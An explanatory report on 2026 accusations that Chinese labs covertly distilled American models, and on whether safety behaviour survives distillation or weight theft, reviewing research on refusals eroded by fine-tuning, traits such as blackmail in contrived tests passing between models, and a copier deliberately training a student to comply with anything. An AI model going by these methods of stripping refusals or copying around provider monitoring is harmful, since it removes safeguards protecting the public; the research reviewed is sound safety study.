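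On 22 July Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to build Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, according to Noqta's *White House Accuses Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic's Fable Model* (2026). Moonshot denied building K3 through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

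The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data the company got by distillation.

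Anthropic's September report raised the numbers by an order of magnitude. It accused seven Chinese firms and gave counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some exchanges for training |
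| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaned up harvested reasoning, and had Claude grade and filter training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

The five counts total about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had apparently set up its own reselling service behind a shell company to collect such transcripts.

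An exchange in this table is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly answered some of their own customers with Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean data it already had. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the software it uses to develop models, ordinary engineering help that would have sped up its work even if it had never trained on Claude's answers. If Anthropic is right about the relayed requests, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in that period may have been testing Claude some of the time.

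On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot too, as reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI's figures were much smaller than Anthropic's. It described an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on the 24th and 25th, and said that people linked to Moonshot were central to it. OpenAI wasn't sure whether all the operators belonged to one group, and said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI gave neither a success rate nor the number of users linked to Moonshot.

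### The Chinese replies

A day later, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use everywhere, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms on this pretext. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to requests for comment.

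Calling distillation normal defends the technique but doesn't address whether anyone used fake accounts. Moonshot's statement about K3 is the most specific denial from an accused company, but it covers only that model. Chinese officials have been more flexible in private. According to The Straits Times, they told American counterparts at a July meeting that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

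The ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, also said American companies' own research reports show that they have "extensively distilled Chinese models". The comparison is imperfect because many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so an American company can distill those models without a false identity. It still undercuts any suggestion that learning from a rival's model is wrong in itself.

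Critics in the West add that the American developers trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it has no bearing on whether the exchanges took place or what the copiers learned from them.

### The agencies' dates

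The joint advisory is the most official of the accusations, and some of its details can be compared with model release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3, a general model, and R1, which was built on V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The twelve models came out as follows.

| Release date | Models on the agencies' list |
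|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, GPT-4 Nano |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear from the name | GPT-4 Mini |

At least nine of the twelve models were not yet public when R1 came out, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to build the model that made it famous. Three or four of them also fall outside the period the agencies gave, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not released until the end of September 2025.

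Product naming may explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept the names when it updated the models, releasing a revised V3 in March 2025, a revised R1 in May, and versions 3.1 and 3.2 later in the year. The agencies may have listed a long campaign covering successive versions under two product names, and got the end date wrong. If so, DeepSeek did distill Claude and GPT-5, but for later models. The mismatch is not evidence that DeepSeek is innocent, and OpenAI's original complaint concerned models that existed at the time. But it does show that nobody checked the list carefully against public release dates, so the advisory's other specifics deserve less weight. The Moonshot list is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

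The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar problem. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. The teacher's answers normally go in near the start of a long post-training process, and Lambert concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3, though it could help later models. The claim isn't impossible, since a few weeks is enough time to collect answers and run a late round of fine-tuning. However, Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Fable. It says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Moonshot could have learned a good deal from Opus, and Anthropic had already accused it of doing so in February.

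The timing also limits what OpenAI's accusation can explain. The surge of requests it reported came eight days after K3's release.

### How much the answers are worth

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disputed this in the same article, and said distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

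The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their importance. Lambert says a supervised fine-tuning dataset usually has around a million prompts with high-quality answers, so Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be far more than one such dataset could use. Much of that traffic was probably discarded answers, experiments, grading and coding help.

In February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens through the exchanges in the first batch of allegations, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect on its next model. Anthropic has since attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in a single fortnight,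 so Lambert's judgment no longer covers the activity attributed to DeepSeek.

Lambert's main argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that copied answers account for a smaller share of the final result as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers gives the student a starting point in a new field, such as a kind of physics problem it can't yet solve at all. The developer must then improve the student by reinforcement learning, which works by making the student's own successful moves more likely. The student therefore has to generate its own attempts rather than use another model's, and generating them takes most of the computation.

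Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and calls the effect of distillation oversold. His best evidence is a second model that DeepSeek described in its paper on R1. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, using no example reasoning. It was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it learned to reason. A company with no model to distill from can also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the attempts that worked. Or it can pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American developers spend billions of dollars on this, and China has plenty of experts. Millidge thinks Chinese companies prefer to distill because it is much cheaper.

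Both men build models partly on synthetic data, and Millidge says that Zyphra distills too, so neither is a neutral party. Millidge's argument also partly supports the agencies. If the alternative is slower and costs more, then distillation saves time and money, which is most of what premise 1 requires. The R1 experiment shows only that a strong laboratory can do without a teacher model for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about skills such as working through a long office task, where checking is harder and a good example to imitate is more useful.

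According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models that year and accepted that this would slow their progress.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) has the most careful public estimate. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, which is roughly the disadvantage of several Chinese firms. It looked at the following evidence:

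- Distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and saved orders of magnitude more on MATH, a set of competition problems.
- Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using six times fewer tokens. Epoch treats this as an upper limit, since other methods contributed too.
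- OpenAI's small "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch "weakly" guesses from this evidence that distillation cuts the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. The estimate mixes savings in tokens, model size and compute, which are not interchangeable, and none of the evidence comes from a covert campaign. If the estimate is about right, distillation matters a great deal but doesn't fully explain a laboratory's capabilities.

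The published gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle how much capability distillation accounts for. On SCSP's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, although the agencies say the harvesting was well under way that year. Later figures put Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. If distillation were the main cause of Chinese gains, one would expect the gap to shrink as the campaigns grew, but it widened for much of 2025. The American companies were also spending more in that period, so the gap might have been even wider without the copying. SCSP says that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from gains due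 to distillation.

### How far students fall short

The clearest measurements come from a distillation that nobody objected to. DeepSeek used R1 to train a set of smaller models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and published their scores. Epoch AI collected the scores and listed each model's size in billions of active parameters, which are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
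|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 3 points of R1 on MATH, 7 on AIME and 9 on GPQA. The smallest scored not far above chance on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. Copied reasoning helped most with problems that can be solved by following a method, and less with problems that also require knowledge, which takes up space in the weights. These students trained on R1's complete reasoning, while a copier who has to extract it from a rival's service will get less of it, and of lower quality.

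Experts can disagree about the effect of similar quantities of data. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, nearly as much, yet he called their effect negligible. Both judgements can be right, because a few billion tokens can greatly improve a small model that has never learned to reason but barely improve a strong one that has. Distillation therefore helps the weakest copiers most, though they still end up well below the teacher because a small model cannot hold everything the teacher knows. A large laboratory starts much closer to the frontier and gains less.

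Anthropic's most worrying claim is that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject, because the student picks up general reasoning. The company bases this on its own research but has published no figures, and it has an interest in the conclusion. The mechanism is plausible, though, since training a model to plan and check its work on ordinary code also makes it better at writing an attack.

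Distillation may not account for most of GLM-5.3's hacking skill. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers first tried to distill Fable's hacking skills, gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill its restricted Mythos models. Yet at the end of September it warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. If both statements are right, Zhipu came close to a model it never had access to. Distilling the other company's model may have been very effective, or most of the skill may have come from Zhipu's own training on hacking exercises. Zhipu had built challenges with checkable answers for that training, and reinforcement learning works well on such challenges.

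For the accused companies, premise 1 holds as a claim about speed and computing power. They probably gained some skills, above all coding, sooner and with several times less computing power than they would otherwise have needed. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they would have had no comparable model without answers from American models, because they can train by reinforcement learning and have already done so without a teacher model. Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether distillation sped them up by two months or twelve. On the latest index scores, Kimi K3 is still 5 points behind Fable 5, the model it supposedly copied.

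## Whether safety behaviour survives distillation

The second premise is that copying a model's capabilities does not copy its safety behaviour. Anthropic predicted this for distillation but published no test of it. Testing it takes care because a copier always starts from an existing student model, which often has safety training of its own. The student's behaviour after distillation depends on how cautious it was at the start, how much of that caution the new training removes, and how much caution it learns from the teacher's answers. Comparing the finished student with the teacher does not separate these effects. Since 2025 researchers have begun to separate them, mostly using models small enough to train in a university.

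### What the copier collects

A distilled student model learns only from the text the copier collects. A copier who wants better programming skills asks the teacher model for programs, and good answers to programming questions contain no refusals. Suppose the teacher would refuse 95 of every 100 requests for help with a poison, and the copier collects 100,000 of its answers about code and mathematics. The collection would contain no examples of the teacher refusing to help with a poison, because the copier never asked it to.

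A few refusals still appear, because models sometimes decline harmless questions. The copier usually discards them because its filter keeps only correct answers. A covert copier also has a reason to avoid asking dangerous questions, since the originator monitors for them and the copier could lose its account.

Distillation cannot transfer system safeguards to the student. When a filter blocks a request, the copier gets an error or a stock message, neither of which contains the filter's rules. Safeguards can still stop the copier from getting the most dangerous answers, as Anthropic says happened to Zhipu with Fable.

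There are also reasons to expect some caution to survive distillation. A student model learns to continue a text as its teacher would, so it picks up manner along with content. If the teacher mentions a drug interaction in an ordinary medical answer, or points out a security hole in code it was only asked to tidy, those habits are in the training data, and filtering for correctness doesn't remove them. Copied answers are also used in supervised fine-tuning, a stage that may matter a great deal for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant traits it studied in Gemini seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The paper warns against assuming that this holds for other model families.

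### A medical model copied for $12

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They treated Meditron-7B, a medical model, as if it were a closed service and sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets. They then trained a student model, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, on 25,000 of the resulting question-and-answer pairs, all of them benign. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The training took 16 hours on one chip and cost about $12 by their estimate.

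They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and an untouched copy of LLaMA-3 8B. The requests covered ten categories, including self-harm, drug misuse and bioterrorism. An automatic classifier marked each reply safe or unsafe. They repeated the test with 5,000 more harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe replies to the 50 requests | Answered instead of refusing | Unsafe replies to the 5,000 requests |
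|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 33 (66%) | 14% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 23 (46%) | 78% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B after distillation | 43 (86%) | 94% | 65.3% |

The student was less safe after distillation than before, and less safe than its teacher. More training data raised the share of unsafe replies to the 50 requests from 76% with 5,000 pairs to 86% with 10,000. Jahan and Sun conclude that distillation transfers skills but not safety.

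The design can't support such a general conclusion. They call the teacher safety-aligned, but it gave unsafe replies to two-thirds of the requests, so it had little safety to pass on. The student even seems to have learned the teacher's failings. The student gave 43 unsafe replies and the teacher 33, and their verdicts differed on only ten of the 50 requests, so the student must have been unsafe on every request where the teacher was, plus ten more. Its verdicts matched the teacher's on 40 requests and its own starting model's on only 28.

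The measurements have problems too. The teacher supposedly answered only 14% of the requests and refused the rest, yet the classifier marked 66% of its replies unsafe. At least half of the replies must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe, so it is hard to know what either number measures. Evidence that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill is also thin. Jahan and Sun judged this by how similar the models' answers were. On one standard measure, the untouched LLaMA model resembled the teacher more closely (0.495) than the student did (0.416), while on another the student was slightly closer.

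The most serious gap is that Jahan and Sun did not train the same LLaMA model on 25,000 medical answers written by people as a control. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the loss might have come from the training itself, regardless of the source of the answers. This matters a great deal for the theft argument because, if any further training does the same damage, a developer who never used a rival's model would have ended up with an equally unsafe one.

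### Separating distillation from ordinary training

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, included a version of that control. They distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same developer, in the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. All three students had already been through safety training. The researchers also fine-tuned each student on the dataset's own reference answers, without a teacher, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests on standard tests. The figures below are from two of those tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, for models trained in the usual chat format.

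| Student | Test | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| LLaMA 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Distillation made every student model more compliant with harmful requests. But ordinary fine-tuning weakened safety slightly more in half of these comparisons, and distillation was far worse only for the LLaMA student on HarmBench. The comparisons on two other tests are unreliable because some of the control results look like fractions printed in a column of percentages.

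Budathoki and colleagues focused mainly on the prompt template, the markers that tell a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. When they left the markers out during distillation, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to only 19.2%, compared with 51.4% when they were included, and Qwen's rate on HarmBench barely changed. The students also improved less at following instructions. The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, but their figures don't quite fit this. The large losses appeared when teacher and student both used the chat format, and when only the student did, Gemma's rate was 18.3%. Whatever the explanation, a formatting choice that a copier might make without considering safety changed Gemma's rate by more than 30 percentage points.

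The student models in these distillation experiments trained partly on the teacher's full probabilities for each word, which someone copying a commercial model usually cannot see. Copying from text alone might preserve safety behaviour better or worse than these results suggest.

Copiers today mostly want reasoning skills. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examines how adding these skills affects safety by comparing reasoning models with matched instruction-following models that had no reasoning training. Some of the reasoning models were distilled from a stronger teacher, while others learned from worked examples or by reinforcement learning. The tests covered safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy, and questions about events after the models' training. The distilled models' safety score, the share of adversarial prompts that failed to draw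 out a harmful answer, fell from 80% to 20%.

That is a larger drop than any in the Budathoki study, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. Models trained by reinforcement learning had no teacher's answers to imitate, and their average toxicity score still rose from 17.7% to 31.4%. Models trained on worked examples reached 41.9%. The worked-example models also became overcautious in places, refusing 83% of harmless questions about right and wrong, while the matched models had refused under 1%. Kini and colleagues' headline chart is easy to misread because no single group of models showed all six of the losses in it. The fall in safety comes from the distilled models, the rise in stereotyping from those trained by reinforcement learning, and the other losses from those trained on worked examples.

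If reinforcement learning also erodes safety, a copier who trains that way instead of distilling, as DeepSeek once did, has the same problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), researchers on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, found that a student can gain traits from its teacher as well as lose them, in a way that nobody could spot by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, they gave a teacher model a trait, such as a favourite animal, and had it write unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They then trained a student on the lists. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, students trained this way named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without that influence. Misaligned behaviour also passed through number lists.

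The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, such as GPT-4.1. A theorem in the same work explains why a shared starting point helps, and Anthropic's alignment blog has a summary.

1. Teacher and student begin with identical weights. The teacher's extra training moves its weights by a small step, d.
2. That step changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a table recording how much each output changes when each weight changes.
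3. The student trains to match the teacher's new outputs. Its first small step is proportional to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
4. To see whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher, multiply the two steps together: d · JᵀJd = |Jd|². A square is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's.

This does not depend on what the data is about, which is why lists of numbers work. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a teacher, and it learned to classify handwritten digits even though its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's digit classifications.

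The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The student then has its own table, J′, so d · J′ᵀJd can be positive or negative. The two models' weights also don't correspond, since the thousandth weight in one serves a different function from the thousandth in the other.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this transfer of traits as the student learning a steering vector, a single direction in the teacher's internal activity that pushes all its outputs slightly the same way. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), teachers paraphrased ordinary sentences, and the student's preference for what its teacher liked rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference passed on even when the sentences contradicted it, as when a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased text calling them bullies.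 A copier who read the data, or had another model read it, would see nothing wrong.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, asked how much of a damaged teacher's behaviour gets through. They worked with two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and distilled each into students from its own family. While each teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, they suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing, at five different strengths. They trained a separate student on the answers from each strength, plus a control student on answers from the intact teacher. Finally they tested everything on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Leaving out the weakest setting, where the teachers hardly changed, the percentages of harmful requests that each model answered were:

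| Suppression of refusal | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The study's transfer ratio divides the student's rise above the control student by the damaged teacher's rise above the intact teacher. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on about three-fifths of the damage. The Llama students were largely unaffected until the teacher had almost stopped refusing, and then took on between a quarter and a third.

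The row with no suppression is the relevant case for a thief copying a well-protected model. After training on a thousand harmless answers from an intact teacher, those students still answered only 2% and 6% of the harmful requests, barely more than their teachers. The collapse in refusals that Jahan and Sun reported is therefore not an inevitable result of distilling on benign data. The sample is small, though, and König and colleagues did not check whether suppressing some unrelated activity would have had a similar effect. About a fifth of the Llama teacher's answers at the strongest suppression setting were also garbled.

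A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers does not share a starting point with Claude. Going by the theory alone, Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, should not reliably transfer to the copy.

### Traits that cross between model families

Several 2026 experiments found traits crossing between model families. For *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a Google DeepMind team trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, varying only which model wrote the answers. One set came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, others from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and another from the open models behind the Olmo 3 training data. The team then looked for odd traits that Gemini had and Olmo did not, such as resorting to blackmail in a contrived test and doubting that the year was 2026.

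Students' scores on these two traits generally rose and fell with their teachers'. Removing the relevant prompts barely helped. When the team deleted the role-play prompts, about 5% of the set, the blackmail persisted. It disappeared when they kept those prompts but took the answers from the Olmo data. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, so the team took the results as evidence against subliminal learning, but they had no complete alternative explanation.

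Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, repeated the exercise with publicly available models, and censorship transferred particularly clearly. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, gave false answers about topics such as Tiananmen about 44% of the time. The student, a small Llama model, initially denied only about 1% of the same facts. Conmy trained it on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, excluding the four that a filter flagged for sensitive content about China. The student then denied about 35% of the facts. Blackmail transferred less readily. It passed from a Gemma model to one student, whose rate rose from about 5% to 26%, but hardly at all to another.

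These traits are quirks and failings, but the question is whether caution transfers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) also tested a safer trait. The researchers trained a teacher agent to prefer actions that can be undone, and its student chose such actions 83% of the time, against 1% for an untrained model. They warn that this may have been plain imitation, because their filter removed only the destructive examples. They also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a certain phrase appeared, and its students did not inherit that habit. The researchers suspect that the teacher may have learned it too weakly. If the result holds up, refusals may not transfer either, because a model refuses only when a request is dangerous, and the copier's prompts contain no dangerous requests.

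*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is the best-controlled test of whether caution itself passes from one model to another in distillation. Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios to make two variants of Qwen3-32B. One leaned towards accepting a risk of harm to people when it helped meet a business goal, and the other leaned towards avoiding it. Both variants and the original model then answered the same science and general-knowledge questions. Tang and Yen trained three smaller models (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B) on only the correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals in the data. They then put each smaller model in charge of simulated operations where it had to choose between its goal and someone's safety.

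The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher, 46% after learning from the original and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite, the figures were 52%, 45% and 28%. Training on correct answers to exam questions therefore passed on some of the teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm, including to a model from another developer. The effect was much weaker when Tang and Yen built the teachers from a Mistral model instead, and Granite hardly changed.

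Much of the signal was in about 2% of the words, where the two teachers would have chosen differently. Excluding those words from training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, but the Qwen gap only from 28 to 20. Having a third model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap. So a copier who wanted only a teacher's skill would find its attitudes hard to filter out.

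On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, however, the students of the cautious teacher were not consistently better at refusing than the students of the harm-accepting one. Tang and Yen's two teachers barely differed in how often they refused, so perhaps there was little difference to pass on. Still, the result suggests that judging harm and refusing harmful requests are separate habits, and that evidence that one passes to students is not evidence that the other does.

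### Three copiers with the same teacher

To see how much depends on the copier, suppose three of them collect the same 100,000 answers about code and science from a teacher model that refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests. All three start with the same student model, which refuses 80.

The first copier wants a safe model. It adds a small set of dangerous requests with refusals as the answers, trains the student to prefer careful replies, and tests the result. This takes little data. Conmy had 20,000 training prompts, and adding 660 more with honest answers from a different teacher cut his student's lying about China from over 30% to about 5%. The copier does not need the originator's refusals either. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a model its own safety teacher by strengthening its internal tendency to refuse, then trained it on 100 harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the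 average rate of harmful answers over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while its average general-ability score hardly changed. The gains were smaller for Llama models. This copier could plausibly finish with a student that refuses 90 or more of the 100 requests.

The second copier, which doesn't care about safety, keeps the correct answers, trains in whatever format its engineers normally use, and releases the model. In the Budathoki experiments, distillation in the chat format raised compliance with harmful requests by 4 to 35 percentage points on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A similar increase here would leave a student that refuses between 45 and 76 of the 100 harmful requests. The student might pick up some of the teacher's judgement without the copier intending or noticing it.

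The third copier wants a model that will help with anything. The teacher's refusals and filters block direct answers about weapons, but the student still gains general skill from the teacher's other answers. The copier then trains the student to comply, and the cautious habits it learned from those answers are unlikely to last. The student might end up refusing five requests in 100.

These three outcomes are invented, but they vary far more than the teacher can account for, and Tang and Yen's measurements support the comparison. They distilled Qwen2.5-7B from both the original teacher and the harm-accepting one, then tried different kinds of further training on each student. Preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, improved both students, but supervised fine-tuning on safety data backfired badly.

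| Further training by the copier | Harmful requests answered: original teacher | Harmful requests answered: harm-accepting teacher | Harm avoided: original teacher | Harm avoided: harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21% | 46% | 31% |
| Preference training | 7% | 4% | 52% | 39% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safety data | 60% | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Changing the teacher altered the rate of harmful answers by at most 3 points, while changing the later training altered it by more than 50. The teacher mattered more for harm avoidance, where a gap of about 13 points remained after preference training. A copier who distills an unsafe model may therefore need more than the usual safety training to remove the inherited behaviour, but may get a small safety benefit without extra training if the teacher is safer.

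Anthropic's phrase "unlikely to retain" therefore fits refusals if the copier does nothing about them, but it fits the teacher's general caution less well. It also overstates how much the copying explains the danger of a copied model. The same students lost about as much safety in several tests when trained without a teacher model, and a copier could restore most of their refusals with a little effort.

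## What safety comes with stolen weights, and how long it lasts

If a thief runs stolen weights unchanged, the model refuses whatever the original would refuse without outside filters. A model distilled from the original, by contrast, may inherit few of its refusals.

There is no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model to study, so the evidence on what happens after one comes from open-weight models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position as a thief, since they hold the file and the developer cannot see or stop what they do with it. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that publishes its weights knows that strangers will alter them, while a closed developer can rely on the filters around its model and may have trained the model itself less heavily to refuse.

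### What stays on the originator's servers

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the originator loses its filters and can no longer check who is using the copy, watch for misuse, enforce its rules or take back a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. A thief who had stolen the updated GPT-4o would still have the faulty version.

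The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such losses as permanent. These losses include the ability to improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, so a stolen copy gets no later safety updates.

Much of the safety of the strongest models may come from protections outside their weights. According to Semafor, Anthropic's Fable switches people who ask even simple questions about biology to a less powerful model. That switch has to happen outside both models' weights, so it would not restrict a thief who had Fable's weights.

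In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared the Chinese model with closed American ones. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure full ability, which left the models in roughly the state a thief would have them. The most capable American models then completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The assessment gives no results with the safeguards on, so it doesn't measure how much they normally prevent.

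Stealing a model's weights can also make the original model less safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because the provider is watching. A thief with an exact copy could look for such flaws in private and then use them against the originator's service.

### Why refusals come off easily

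Safety training leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge in place and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described such late-stage training as a thin "wrapper" around the model's underlying capabilities.

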